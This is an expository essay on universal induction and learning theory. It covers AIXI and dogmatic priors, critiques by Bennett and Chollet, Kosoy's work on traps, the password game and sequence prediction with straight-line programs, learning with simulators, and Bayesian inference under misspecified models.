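AIXI extends Solomonoff induction from sequences to environments that respond to the agent. For sequences alone, there is a strong guarantee. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, state it as follows: on any sequence *x* of 0s and 1s that a program can generate, Solomonoff induction makes at most *K*(*x*) errors. (Elsewhere they give the limit as a multiple of *K*(*x*).)

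The reasoning is the same as for the halving algorithm, with weights in place of a count. The programs start with a total weight of at most 1, and each error removes at least half of the remaining weight. The shortest program for *x* always remains, with a weight of 2^(−*K*(*x*)), so there can be at most *K*(*x*) errors. The error bound for a learner that excludes no computable sequence therefore depends only on the complexity of the sequence it meets. In the household that repeats every eight days, the specialised learner could make eight mistakes, while the universal learner might make eight plus the number of bits it takes to write "repeat this pattern".

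That number depends on the programming language. In the theory, the language is a choice of *universal Turing machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. If one machine can imitate another using a translator *c* bits long, no sequence is more than *c* bits more complex on the first machine than on the second. Changing machines therefore adds at most a constant to the limit on errors, whatever the sequence. Legg and Hutter expect the constant to be small for reasonable machines.

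The constant matters little only if the learner makes enough predictions. Suppose that the translator takes 1,000 bits, which allows 1,000 extra errors. Over a million predictions, that is only 0.1%, but a learner that makes only 500 predictions could get every one wrong without exceeding the limit. Leike and Hutter point out more generally that the bound gives no guarantee if the shortest program for a sequence is longer than the learner's lifetime. For sequences of any fixed length, the machine can be chosen to produce any preferences. So although Solomonoff induction excludes very little, its success over a short lifetime depends on the choice of machine, which its definition leaves open.

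### Priors that experience cannot correct

A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, so a bad prior does only limited damage. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter show that, for this reason, no constant limits the damage that can result from the choice of universal Turing machine, which determines AIXI's prior.

In their first example, an agent has two possible actions and lives for exactly *m* steps. On their specially built machine, every program begins with *m* extra bits, and each bit determines whether the machine swaps the two actions at one step. All patterns of swaps have equal weight, so the agent expects the same reward from both actions at every step. Every policy is then optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how its programmer told it to break ties. The machine is contrived, because its shortest program is longer than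 the agent's life and the trick fails if the agent lives longer than *m* steps.

The second example, the *dogmatic prior*, is harder to dismiss. Leike and Hutter start with any policy that a program can carry out, such as "do nothing". They then define an environment that behaves exactly as an ordinary universal mixture would predict while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it, an outcome they call hell. Their new prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is any small positive number.

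If ε is 0.01, the threat has about 99% of the total weight. Values here lie between 0 and 1, so even if disobeying earned perfect rewards under the ordinary mixture, the agent would value it at no more than 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. It therefore sticks to the policy as long as it expects a value above 0.01 from doing so. AIXI will explore if its prospects fall below that level, but otherwise it may never try anything else.

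Evidence does not weaken the agent's belief in the threat while it obeys, because the threatening environment and the ordinary mixture give the same probabilities to everything it sees, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights unchanged. The agent may also be an excellent predictor. For any history it can reach by obeying, the dogmatic mixture's probability is (1 + ε)/2 times the ordinary mixture's, so its total log loss over a lifetime is less than one bit higher.

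Requiring short translators to and from some reference machine would not rule out such priors. Leike and Hutter calculated that running the reference machine's programs on the dogmatic machine takes about −log₂ ε extra bits, which is 7 bits when ε is 0.01. They also found that the translator in the other direction needs little more than descriptions of the reference machine, the policy and ε. A 7-bit handicap would add at most about seven errors to a predictor's total, but it can make an agent miss everything it would have found by exploring.

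The resulting behaviour can be worse than chance. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the protected policy gets every third bit right. AIXI then earns an average of 1/3 per bit, although tossing a coin would earn 1/2. If AIXI maximises only its next reward, it does predict well, because possible later losses don't affect its choice. In a *bandit problem*, where an agent chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts, a dogmatic prior can make it keep playing any machine that pays something.

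The problem also arises for agents other than AIXI and for smaller hypothesis classes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to classes that do not contain the mixture. It pairs each environment with a much more heavily weighted one that behaves identically until the agent disobeys.

These results also undermine the Legg–Hutter measure, because AIXI is sure to get the top score only if the measure and the agent use the same machine. For any version of the measure, Leike and Hutter can construct an AIXI that scores as close as they like to the minimum. They can also leave AIXI unchanged and choose a version of the measure that puts 99.9% of the weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to perfect rewards. AIXI then scores at most 0.001. For any computable policy, even "do nothing", there is a version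 of the measure under which its score is close to the highest possible.

Hutter had earlier defended AIXI, without mentioning weights, on the ground that it is *Pareto optimal*. A policy is Pareto optimal if no rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If a rival beats a policy in some environment, the two must at some point respond differently to the same history. The class also contains an environment that reproduces this history, then gives perfect rewards for ever if the agent makes the original policy's choice and nothing if it makes any other. The rival does worse there, so the original policy is still Pareto optimal.

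*Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* proves that Solomonoff-style prediction is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative can do better in one environment without doing worse in another. It also describes how giving one environment more weight improves predictions there, probably at the expense of others. In a class of environments this broad, even an agent that does nothing is Pareto optimal.

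Narrowing the class of environments can restore a meaningful guarantee of performance. In 2007, Legg and Hutter cited proofs that AIXI performs optimally in the long run wherever a general agent can, and they listed bandit problems among the examples. Leike and Hutter point out that the underlying theorem does not apply to the class of all computable environments, because no single policy eventually does well in all of them. The theorem does apply to an agent that plans further and further ahead and considers only *ergodic* Markov decision processes, in which it can always find its way back from any situation. These include bandit problems. A Bayesian agent built only for ergodic environments therefore has a guarantee that AIXI, which considers all computable environments, lacks.

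Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. Tor Lattimore designed such an agent. Its average shortfall from the best attainable value shrinks to zero in every computable environment, whichever machine defines its prior. Leike and Hutter doubt that this property is a good standard, because the agent has to try actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous, and because it can meet the standard by making a mistake that leaves it in a situation where no agent could do well.

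### Bennett's objection and alternative

Bennett (2022), in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, concludes from these results that AIXI's claimed performance is subjective. He represents an agent's program as *f*₁, the interpreter that runs it as *f*₂, and the reality in which it pursues its goals as *f*₃. Success depends on *f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁)), so a claim that *f*₁ is intelligent leaves out the interpreter and the reality. Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, extends the objection to the idea of intelligent software, which he compares to Descartes's belief in a mind separate from the body.

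He is right that AIXI's optimality is relative to a machine, but wrong about why. The universal machine in AIXI's definition determines the lengths of the programs, and through them the prior, rather than serving as the hardware that runs the agent. Two copies of AIXI with identical bodies in the same world could still behave differently if their priors differed.

Bennett proposes choosing the *weakest* explanation instead of the shortest. Among the rules that fit the examples, the learner picks the one compatible with the most possible statements, so the rule is no more specific than it has to be. He considers weakness objective because it depends on what a rule permits, not on how long the rule takes to write down. A program can also compute it if the vocabulary of statements is finite. He states that no other criterion lets a learner learn more efficiently from examples.

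That result assumes that all tasks are equally likely. Bennett defends the assumption by arguing that any other distribution would imply that the environment favors some goals. But the set of tasks depends on the vocabulary, so "equally likely" means something different for each vocabulary, and he states the result for a fixed one. His measure is therefore relative too, in this case to the vocabulary. Its advantage is that the vocabulary is meant to describe a particular physical system, such as one specific computer, so there is a fact about which vocabulary is right.

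### Simplicity relative to information already held

Ebtekar and colleagues also accept that simplicity has no absolute meaning. They propose to measure it from an *information vantage point*, which consists of everything the learner can already look up. For a program running on a computer, this would include the files, the installed software and the internet. A predictor counts as simple if a short program with access to all this can produce it. Even an enormous language model can then count as simple, because a short program can download and run it. A short program can also fetch a more suitable programming language if one is available, so the original choice of machine matters much less.

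Call the information already held *q*, and let *M*^*q* be Solomonoff induction with access to it. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that for any data *x* and any rival predictor with code *p*,

loss of *M*^*q* on *x* − loss of *p* on *x* ≤ *I*^*q*(*p* : *x*) + a constant.

The loss is again log loss. *I*^*q*(*p* : *x*) is roughly how many bits shorter the description of *x* would be if someone who already had *q* also had *p*. A rival can therefore beat the learner by a large margin only if its code contains information about *x* that the learner lacks. A program that stored next year's sporting results would beat *M*^*q* at predicting them, but nobody could write that program now.

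An older kind of bound limited the regret by the complexity of the rival's entire code, while the new one counts only the information that code contains about the data. Suppose a rival consists of a short program and an endless supply of random bits. Its code is infinitely complex, so the older bound is useless, but random bits contain almost no information about the data, so the new bound stays small. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can create information about the data from nothing, even with the help of randomness. An engineer can still improve the learner by giving it more of what she already knows.

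The usefulness of background information does not depend on how much of it is available. Jorge Luis Borges imagined a library containing every possible 410-page book. Such a library would be useless because directions to the right book would be as complex as the book itself.

This is a good answer to the complaint that the choice of machine is arbitrary, at least for prediction, because what a learner has access to is a fact about its situation. The hidden constant still depends on a reference machine, though Ebtekar and colleagues argue that one can choose a machine that keeps it small. The theorem also guarantees only that no predictor the learner could realistically have used would have done much better than *M*^*q*, which may still predict badly. Like ordinary Solomonoff induction, *M*^*q* is an ideal that no computer can run, and Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that several writers,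 including Sterkenburg, dispute its standing as the ideal.

The theorem does not solve the problem of the dogmatic prior, because it bounds log loss on the data a learner sees, and by that measure a dogmatic agent is within one bit of an open-minded one. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that versions of AIXI based on *M*^*q* could help people anticipate how future AI agents will behave, but a bound on prediction loss cannot show that such an agent would explore enough to act well.

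### Chollet's measure

Neither the Legg–Hutter measure nor AIXI distinguishes what an agent learns from what its designer gave it. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up every answer in a huge table. Legg and Hutter reply that if the table brings success in a wide enough range of environments, the machine is intelligent by their definition, however absurd its workings. Leike and Hutter show that a table of what AIXI would do in its first *k* steps, followed by any fixed action, scores as close to AIXI as one likes if *k* is large enough. Bennett objects that such a table fails as soon as one adds an environment its author did not foresee.

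François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) counts built-in knowledge against the agent. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a stated scope of tasks, given its priors, its experience and how difficult it is to generalise from that experience. "Priors" means all the relevant knowledge present at the start, not only weights on hypotheses. Roughly, the formula divides the difficulty of generalising by the sum of priors and experience, then averages the result over the tasks. Bennett summarises this as how little information a system needs to become skilled.

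Suppose two programs reach the same standard at chess. One starts with a library of openings and a hand-written method for evaluating positions, and the other starts with only the rules and learns the rest from a modest number of games. Both get the same credit for chess under the Legg–Hutter measure. The second gets more under Chollet's, because it reached the same skill with less information. A program that started with the rules and then played a billion games might lose that advantage, since Chollet's measure also gives less credit for skill that took more experience to acquire.

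The assumptions behind the two definitions differ most in scope. Legg and Hutter try to include every environment and then need weights to make the sum finite. Chollet expects the evaluator to name the tasks, and defines a system's intelligence relative to them. He is mainly interested in tasks that people can do, and the puzzles in his own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), are supposed to require only basic knowledge that all people share. Because this assumption is explicit, an evaluator can try to give two systems the same starting knowledge before comparing them. Measurement is still difficult, because Chollet's formal definition measures priors and experience by the lengths of programs. Like Legg and Hutter's definition, it therefore cannot be computed exactly and depends on a choice of machine.

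Penalizing prior knowledge is useful for comparing learners, but it is a poor guide to building one. Legg's theorem about predictors implies that a program guaranteed to learn very complex sequences must itself be complex. A designer who wants an agent to work from the start has good reason to include any reliable knowledge available, even though the penalty will then lower the agent's score.

### Whether intelligence requires a guarantee

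A designer can also ask what a prior has to achieve in order to be a good one. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* updates a research programme that Kosoy first described in 2018, and in the online discussion of that first version, Kosoy and some of the readers disagreed about this. Kosoy wanted a definition of intelligence to include a guarantee that the agent does well in all or most environments of a broad class. The alternative is an agent that does well on average under its own prior, with a prior that happens to suit our world. (Nobody was asking for success in every computable environment, since some of them contain irreversible mistakes that no agent could know to avoid.)

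Kosoy's main argument was that human success does not look like luck. People evolved to survive in a prehistoric environment and later landed on the moon. If evolution had only collected separate tricks for our ancestors' problems, it would be astonishing for those tricks to work on such different ones. A simple algorithm that solves a very broad range of problems, if one exists, has a fair chance of being found by trial and error because it is simple. One commenter preferred a view between these two, that intelligence is a large collection of innovations, each useful across a fairly broad range of tasks. The commenter argued that the human body has no simple core either, yet can manipulate all sorts of objects. Kosoy replied that the body does have a simple core, since a spine, jointed limbs and fingers would be enough for nearly everything people do with their bodies.

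Kosoy also worried about what the discussion called "Bayesian paranoia", in which an agent might believe, for example, that lifting its left arm will plausibly send it to hell. A simplicity prior gives this hypothesis some weight because it is simple, and an agent that never lifts the arm will never learn otherwise, which makes this a simple case of the dogmatic prior. Kosoy contrasted this agent with the early experimenters on electricity and magnetism, who arguably knew too little physics to be certain that they would not destroy the world. They went ahead, and Kosoy took their success as evidence that some optimism is part of rationality.

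One commenter replied that evolution selects the prior. Evolution tests many priors, simple ones are plentiful, and animals with bad ones leave fewer descendants. Selection therefore explains why the survivors' priors suit this world, and no guarantee about other worlds is needed. The commenter conceded that evolution can find a simple prior that works here only if one exists, and that Bayesian reasoning does not show that one must. An agent with unlimited computing power could be born knowing the laws of physics, if they are simple enough, but there is no similar argument for agents with limited computing power.

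The appeal to evolution explains why animals are not afraid to lift their limbs, but it is less convincing about the moon. In Ebtekar and colleagues' toy model of evolution, the survivors did better than chance on new tests only if the first generation was uneven. So a prior that evolution selected still depends on some further regularity to succeed on new problems, and Kosoy wanted the theory to identify that regularity. A designer is also in a weaker position than evolution, which had billions of years to discard failures.

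By the end, the two sides were closer. Kosoy agreed that evolution should produce a prior that roughly compresses the real laws of physics, is simple enough to find, and gives the true environment a high probability. Kosoy added that the prior should be approximately learnable, because an agent can give the true environment a high probability and still not perform well in it. The dogmatic agent, for example, can predict everything it sees and never find out what it is missing.

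A later comment under the blog post *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* makes the stronger claim that any reasonable algorithm for learning from rewards must have an average regret that vanishes in the limit, relative to some natural prior. This claim depends on which priors count as "natural", because Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable policy, including one that does nothing, there is a universal prior under which its average regret is as small as one likes.

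## How much structure fast learning requires

A designer who does not know where an agent will work needs assumptions that hold almost everywhere and still let the agent learn quickly on a real computer. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes two extremes, neither of which meets both requirements. AIXI considers every computable environment, but no computer can run it. Small *Markov decision processes* are easy to learn but too crude to model the world.

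### What a Markov decision process assumes

A Markov decision process has a set of states and a set of actions. The current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward, regardless of how the agent reached the current state. For a robot in a maze, the state could be the square it is on, since the effect of moving left depends on the square and not on the robot's route.

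This assumption can greatly reduce the amount of learning needed. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives the example of a "combination lock", a chain of states in which one action leads to the next state and the other ends the attempt. If the chain has 20 choices and a reward at the end, an agent that acts at random will complete it about once in 2²⁰ (1,048,576) attempts. An agent that records what each action did in each state will fail at most 20 times, because every failure reveals the right action in one more state. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) makes the same comparison. If an agent treats each sequence of past actions as a separate situation, the number of situations grows exponentially with the length of the lock, while the number of Markov states grows only linearly.

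The agent has to see which state it is in. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) describes a combination lock with just two hidden states, good and bad. Every observation before the last step is the same, so the agent learns nothing until the attempt is over. It again needs a number of attempts exponential in the length of the combination.

When there are few states and the agent can see them, an algorithm can learn to act nearly optimally in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Kosoy lists three drawbacks of such algorithms: they assume that the agent can undo every mistake, they usually have no preference for simple explanations, and they cannot represent a sophisticated model of the world.

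### A world of many objects

Small processes cannot represent much of the world because the numbers of states of separate objects multiply. If there are *n* objects and each can be in *k* states, the world has *k*ⁿ states. A kitchen with 30 objects, each in one of four places, has 4³⁰ arrangements, or about 10¹⁸. A robot that saw a billion of them every second would need 36 years to see them all once. A general learner of Markov decision processes has to learn about each arrangement separately, because it assumes no connection between what happens in one state and what happens in another.

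If the objects never affected each other, the robot could instead learn 30 small processes with four states each, or 120 states in total. That assumption makes the problem easy, but it fails when moving a plate also moves the cup on it.

Kosoy therefore wants a *compositional* language, one that describes a large environment as a combination of simpler parts. One candidate can put processes that don't interact side by side and arrange processes with different timescales in a hierarchy. For any environment described in this language, a computer can find the best policy in time polynomial in the length of the description. This result assumes the agent already knows the environment, and in 2023 Kosoy still listed regret bounds for learning an unknown one as future work. AIXI's language of computer programs is far more expressive, but a program may run for any length of time or never stop. Limiting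 the running time typically produces an agent that a computer could run in principle but not in practice.

### Traps

A *trap* is an irreversible transition after which an agent can no longer do well. Suppose that in one environment action A leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and action B leads to 0 forever, and that in a second environment the effects are reversed. The agent has to choose before it has any evidence about which environment it is in. If it picks A with probability *p*, it chooses wrongly with probability 1 − *p* in the first environment and *p* in the second, and at least one of these is 1/2 or more. Over 1,000 steps, its expected regret is therefore at least 500 in one of the two environments, however well it is designed. Like the halving algorithm when given two hypotheses about a sequence, this agent makes at most one mistake, but that mistake loses it the reward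 at every later step.

No agent can be guaranteed low regret across a class that contains both environments, and AIXI's class does. The usual remedy is to assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. Kosoy objects that jumping off a cliff is often irreversible, and that the problem is especially acute around other agents, because they remember what happened. But without the assumption, even approximating the best policy for a given prior becomes NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known and few computer scientists expect one. This is true even with only a handful of deterministic hypotheses.

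A weaker assumption is that the designer knows some safe actions in advance. The agent starts by exploring only those, and what it learns may show that other actions are safe. One can then compare the agent with the best policy that uses only actions it could have discovered to be safe. This would suit a robot that starts on level ground some way from the cliff. The assumption does not help in the example with A and B, where neither action is known to be safe. Kosoy adds that an agent with a rich set of hypotheses can establish safety only approximately.

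### The password game

Even without traps, an agent that acts can face a problem that a predictor does not. A simple game shows that no general regret bound can grow only as fixed powers of the environment's description length and of the time it takes to get from one state to another. Kosoy considered such a bound, which would have been useful in environments like the kitchen, because the kitchen has 10¹⁸ states but a fairly short description.

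The agent types *n* bits into a terminal and submits them. The correct password takes it to a state with a reward of 1, where it can stay. Any other string takes it back to the start. The agent gets no reward or hint until it submits the correct password.

If *n* is 20, there are 1,048,576 possible passwords. An agent that tries each one at most once needs about 524,000 attempts on average, or 11 million steps at 21 steps per attempt. Yet the password adds only 20 bits to the description of the game, and an agent that already knew the password could get from any state to any other in about 40 steps. With a 30-bit password, the description is 10 bits longer and the search takes about a thousand times as many attempts.

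With a list of 2²⁰ hypotheses, the halving algorithm would make at most 20 mistakes in predicting the terminal's responses. These predictions are easy because "rejected" is nearly always correct, but they don't help an agent find the password, since each rejected password removes only one hypothesis.

A designer could rule out such games by assumption. Kosoy mentions work by Ronca and De Giacomo, who assume that an agent acting at random has a good chance of reaching every state. Random typing finds a 20-bit password about once in a million attempts, so their assumption excludes the game, but Kosoy thinks it excludes too much else. Kosoy proposes separating the structured from the purely random information in an environment. The agent would have to learn the structure, and a failure to guess the password would count as bad luck. This seems a fair way to judge an agent, although finding the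 password would still take as long.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls the assumption it seeks a "frugal universal prior". This prior would favour simple hypotheses and be rich enough to model the real world, but it would include only environments for which a computer can find a nearly optimal policy in reasonable time. If there are no traps, there should also be a fast learning algorithm with a good regret bound. Kosoy finds it plausible that deep learning already relies on a prior like this, although nobody has worked out what it is.

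### Sequences with hierarchical structure

In *Stringological sequence prediction I*, Kosoy (2026) starts with the easier problem of predicting a sequence without acting on it. Kosoy seeks a method that is fast, has a proven mistake bound, and becomes almost perfect on a wide variety of patterned sequences. Solomonoff induction has such a bound and covers a wide variety of sequences, but no computer can run it. Deep networks are fast and predict text extremely well, but they lack strong proven mistake bounds. Context-tree weighting, a statistical method, is fast and has proven guarantees, but when there is no randomness, these may cover only sequences that repeat with a fixed period.

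An algorithm that knows nothing about its subject has to rely on some property that many subjects share. Kosoy suggests hierarchical structure, in which wholes consist of recurring parts, which consist of smaller recurring parts. A *straight-line program* describes a sequence this way, using a list of rules that each define a name as a string of symbols and other names, with no circular definitions. For "abracadabra", one rule could define X as "abra" and another could define the whole word as X c a d X. The program's size is the number of symbols and names in its definitions, which is 4 + 5 = 9 here, compared with 11 letters in the word.

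The saving grows quickly when rules build on one another. The Fibonacci word, for example, is built from the strings 0 and 01. Each new string is the latest one followed by the one before it, which gives 010, 01001 and so on. Ten rules with two items each produce a string of 144 symbols.

The prediction method uses LZ77, a compression scheme from the 1970s that cuts a sequence into pieces, each either a new symbol or the longest possible copy of something earlier in the sequence. To predict the next symbol, Kosoy's algorithm finds every earlier occurrence of the unfinished piece and chooses the symbol that followed it most often. If the unfinished piece is "abr", and the earlier text has "abra" five times and "abru" once, the algorithm predicts "a". If the next symbol never followed "abr" before, a new piece begins.

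This is the halving algorithm again. Within a piece, the hypotheses are the earlier positions from which the piece could be a copy. In a sequence of length *n* there are fewer than *n* of them, and the true source is among them, so there are at most log₂ *n* mistakes in a piece, plus one for its first symbol. With *m* pieces, the total is at most

*m*(1 + log₂ *n*),

which Kosoy abbreviates to O(*m* log *n*). The number of pieces never exceeds the size of the smallest straight-line program for the sequence, so a short program guarantees few mistakes. The algorithm stores only the list of pieces, which keeps its memory small on very repetitive sequences, and it needs only polynomial time.

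### A million symbols from 39 rules

The Thue–Morse sequence starts with 0. At each stage, one appends a copy of everything so far with the 0s and 1s swapped:

0, 01, 0110, 01101001, …

The sequence never settles into a repeating cycle, so a learner that assumes a fixed period, like the eight-step learner, will not learn it. After 20 doublings, the sequence has 1,048,576 symbols.

A straight-line program needs two names for each length, A for the sequence and B for its swapped copy. It starts with A₁ = 01 and B₁ = 10, then sets A₂ = A₁B₁ and B₂ = B₁A₁, and so on up to A₂₀. That takes 20 rules for the As and 19 for the Bs, each with two items, so the size is 78. The sequence therefore has at most 78 pieces, and the bound is 78 × 21 = 1,638 mistakes, or about 0.16% of the symbols.

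Another algorithm in the same paper does even better. It stores the blocks of 2, 4, 8 and more symbols that it has seen, and predicts that the current block will continue like an earlier one. Kosoy traces it through the first 16 symbols, where it errs only at positions 1, 2, 4 and 8, counting from zero. At position 8, for instance, the only complete block of eight symbols is 01101001, so the algorithm predicts that the next block will also start with a 0. The next block is instead the swapped copy, which starts with a 1. The algorithm errs again at every later power of two, for a total of 20 mistakes in the first 1,048,576 symbols.

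This algorithm performs so well because its block lengths are powers of two. Its guarantee depends on the size of the automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of states, needed to compute each symbol from the digits of its position, and those digits depend on the base. In one of Kosoy's examples, the sequence alternates between runs of two letters. If each run is 2²⁰ letters long, 23 states are enough in base 2, but base 3 requires at least 531,440. There is usually no reason to expect one base to suit the data better than another. Straight-line programs remove the need to choose a base, because a sequence with a small automaton in any base also has a short straight-line program if the automaton reads the digits from left to right.

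### How much an assumption has to exclude

Kosoy also proves a general theorem about how restrictive such an assumption must be. The theorem covers any measure that assigns each sequence a complexity *m*, subject to some mild conditions. A predictor is called efficient if the number of mistakes it makes on a sequence of length *n* is at most *m* + 1 times a fixed polynomial in log *m* and log *n*. An efficient predictor exists if and only if the *logarithm* of the number of sequences with length *n* and complexity at most *m* has a bound of the same form.

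If there are few enough simple sequences, the halving algorithm can run through a list of them and make few mistakes. (In the full proof, the predictor isn't given *m* or *n* in advance, so it starts with low guesses and at least doubles them when they prove too small.) For the converse, Kosoy treats the predictor as a compression method. Anyone with a copy of the predictor can reconstruct a sequence from a list of its mistakes, by running it and correcting each mistake on the list. In a binary sequence of 1,048,576 symbols, it takes 20 bits to give the position of a mistake and one more to give the correct symbol. With at most 40 mistakes, and 21 bits for the number of mistakes, 861 bits are enough. So a predictor can do this well on at most about 2⁸⁶¹ of the 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ possible sequences.

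An assumption that makes fast learning possible must therefore exclude almost all sequences, at least in the sense that the learner will do badly on them. The theorem limits how many sequences can remain but not which ones, just as counting gave no way to choose between the lines and the cubics. It also does not account for computing time. The halving algorithm in the proof may have to go through exponentially many sequences, so the fast algorithm for straight-line programs needed a separate proof.

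### More expressive languages and their cost

Straight-line programs are good at describing stretches that recur whole, but less suited to interleaved patterns, such as a sequence whose odd positions follow one rule and whose even positions follow another. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (Kosoy, 2026) covers these with equations that set the symbols at one set of evenly spaced positions equal to those at another. The predictor still runs in polynomial time and makes O(*m* log *n*) mistakes, where *m* is now the number of equations and individually specified symbols, but Kosoy found no meaningful bound on its memory. *Stringological sequence prediction III* (Kosoy, 2026) allows only interleaving that follows a regular layered scheme. For suitably structured sequences, the memory then grows only as a power of log *n*, and the total running time is almost proportional to *n*. In these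 results, wider coverage comes with greater use of memory and time as well as more mistakes, and whether this is unavoidable is an open question.

All three papers cover only deterministic sequences, and noise would quickly weaken the bounds. If someone flipped 10,000 symbols in a sequence of a million and each flip started one new LZ77 piece, the limit on mistakes would rise by about 210,000. The bound is also useless when the pieces in a sequence of a million average fewer than about 21 symbols, because *m*(1 + log₂ *n*) is then larger than *n*. Ordinary prose seldom repeats earlier prose for that long, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for text, although the algorithm might still predict it fairly well. The results also apply only to prediction, where the predictor's guesses never affect the sequence. Traps and passwords cannot arise in that setting, and an agent that acts would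 need further assumptions to deal with them.

### Cases that an efficient program could generate

In *Learning with Simulators*, Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026) make an assumption about how the data arise. In their setting, a learner sees a case, predicts a yes-or-no label, and is then told the correct one. For example, it might use each day's weather readings to predict whether a bridge will ice over.

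They assume that the labels follow a fixed rule from a known class with a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of cases that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. For example, the rules "it ices over below *c* degrees", one for each *c*, have a VC dimension of 1, because a single day can get either label, but no value of *c* labels the warmer of two days icy and the colder one not icy.

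Learning theory usually also assumes that the cases are independent, which is false for weather, because today's weather affects tomorrow's. But if any sequence of cases is allowed, even the temperature rule can't be learned. An opponent can always choose a temperature between those of the coldest day known to be safe and the warmest day known to be icy, and then declare the prediction wrong.

Voitovych and colleagues replace independence with the assumption that some program could generate the cases in polynomial time, with the help of random bits. They justify this by the widespread belief that efficient computation can simulate natural processes. They prove that for any class with a fixed VC dimension and any polynomial limit on the program's running time, a single algorithm learns from cases generated by any program within that limit, without being told which one.

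The algorithm first builds a simulator that mixes the possible generating programs, giving more weight to shorter ones. It draws many cases from the simulator and lists every way the rules in the class could label them. It constructs one candidate rule for each labelling. It then predicts by picking candidates at random, and candidates that make mistakes become less likely to be picked. If a short program generates the real cases, the simulator will produce similar ones often enough for at least one candidate to agree with the true rule on almost all the real cases.

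The algorithm can learn to label cases without having to predict the cases themselves. Under standard assumptions in cryptography, some efficient programs produce output that no other efficient program can predict, but the algorithm can still learn to label that output.

The guarantee is very broad, but it can be extremely slow to take effect. Let *d* be the VC dimension and *K* the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the cases within the time limit. After *T* rounds, the expected regret is at most a constant times

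*d* log *T* + *d* × 2^(*K* + 2 log *K*).

If *d* is 1 and *K* is only 10, the second term is about 100,000. If *K* is 20, it is about 420 million so, ignoring the constant, the bound is uninformative until the learner has seen hundreds of millions of cases. A realistic program for the weather would be much longer than 20 bits. Voitovych and colleagues note that another algorithm reduces the second term to *d* × *K*, but its running time is exponential in the number of rounds.

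The true rule also has to be in the class. If it is not, no algorithm that draws a finite number of complete simulated histories can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, even if the simulator is perfect and the class is as simple as the temperature rules. A more powerful simulator, which can continue the actual history so far, overcomes this problem. With a perfect simulator of this kind and a subroutine that finds the best-fitting rule in the class, regret grows only as √(*dT*) and the running time is polynomial.

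Under the same cryptographic assumptions, no efficient program can continue histories in this way for the mixture of all efficient processes. Efficient programs can do so for narrower families, such as systems in which each state is an unknown linear function of the previous one plus random noise. A designer who assumes a stable system of this kind can use a polynomial-time algorithm that works even when no rule in the class fits the labels.

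## What theory says happens when an assumption is false

Most of the guarantees described so far hold only if the learner's hypothesis class contains the truth. If it doesn't, the damage depends on how the class is wrong and what the learner uses its predictions for.

### Prediction with the wrong hypotheses

A Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are all false usually still settles on one of them. Robert Berk showed in 1966 that, under certain conditions, the learner's probability concentrates on the hypothesis closest to the truth in *relative entropy* (Kullback–Leibler divergence). Relative entropy is the average extra log loss per observation from predicting with the hypothesis instead of the true probabilities.

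Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, but a learner considers only two possibilities, a 45% chance of heads and a 99% chance. The relative entropy from the true distribution is 0.18 bits per toss for the 45% hypothesis and 1.12 bits for the 99% hypothesis, which is penalized heavily for giving tails only a 1% chance. If the learner starts with equal weights and sees 14 heads in 20 tosses, it will consider 45% about 445,000 times as likely as 99%. It will then bet on tails and lose 70% of its bets, whereas the 99% hypothesis would have led it to bet on heads and win 70%. A hypothesis can therefore be the closest to the truth in relative entropy and still lead to worse decisions than another.

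In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) studied a problem where this conflict does not arise. Their learner fits a curve to points and assumes each point's height is the curve's height plus Gaussian noise. In such models, the hypothesis closest in relative entropy also has the smallest average squared error, so a learner that found it would predict as well as any hypothesis in the class.

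In their simplest experiment, they tossed a fair coin for each data point. After heads, they drew *x* at random between −1 and 1 and set *y* to noise centred on 0. After tails, they placed the point at exactly (0, 0). The hypothesis class contained polynomials of degree up to 50, including the best curve, the flat line *y* = 0. The only false assumption was that the noise is equally large at every *x*.

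With 100 points, ordinary Bayesian inference produced a curve far from the flat line it should have found. It predicted very well when Grünwald and van Ommen removed the points at (0, 0), even though those points lie exactly on that line.

This happens because a Bayesian learner predicts with a mixture of hypotheses, and the mixture can have a lower log loss than any single hypothesis in the class. Here each hypothesis has the same noise everywhere, but a mixture of curves that agree near *x* = 0 and disagree elsewhere correctly gives predictions that are more certain near 0 and less certain elsewhere. Grünwald and van Ommen conclude that the good log loss causes the bad squared error.

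Grünwald and van Ommen also ran experiments with many separate inputs, only four of which affected the outcome. Ordinary Bayesian inference eventually recovered from the false noise assumption, but it needed far more data when the class allowed up to 100 inputs than when it allowed up to 50. When the noise assumption was true, the extra inputs made almost no difference. The results suggest that the learner would never recover if the number of inputs were unlimited. They did not prove this, although Grünwald and John Langford had proved a similar failure for a more artificial classification problem. Grünwald and van Ommen describe their own data as "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data cause the same problem.

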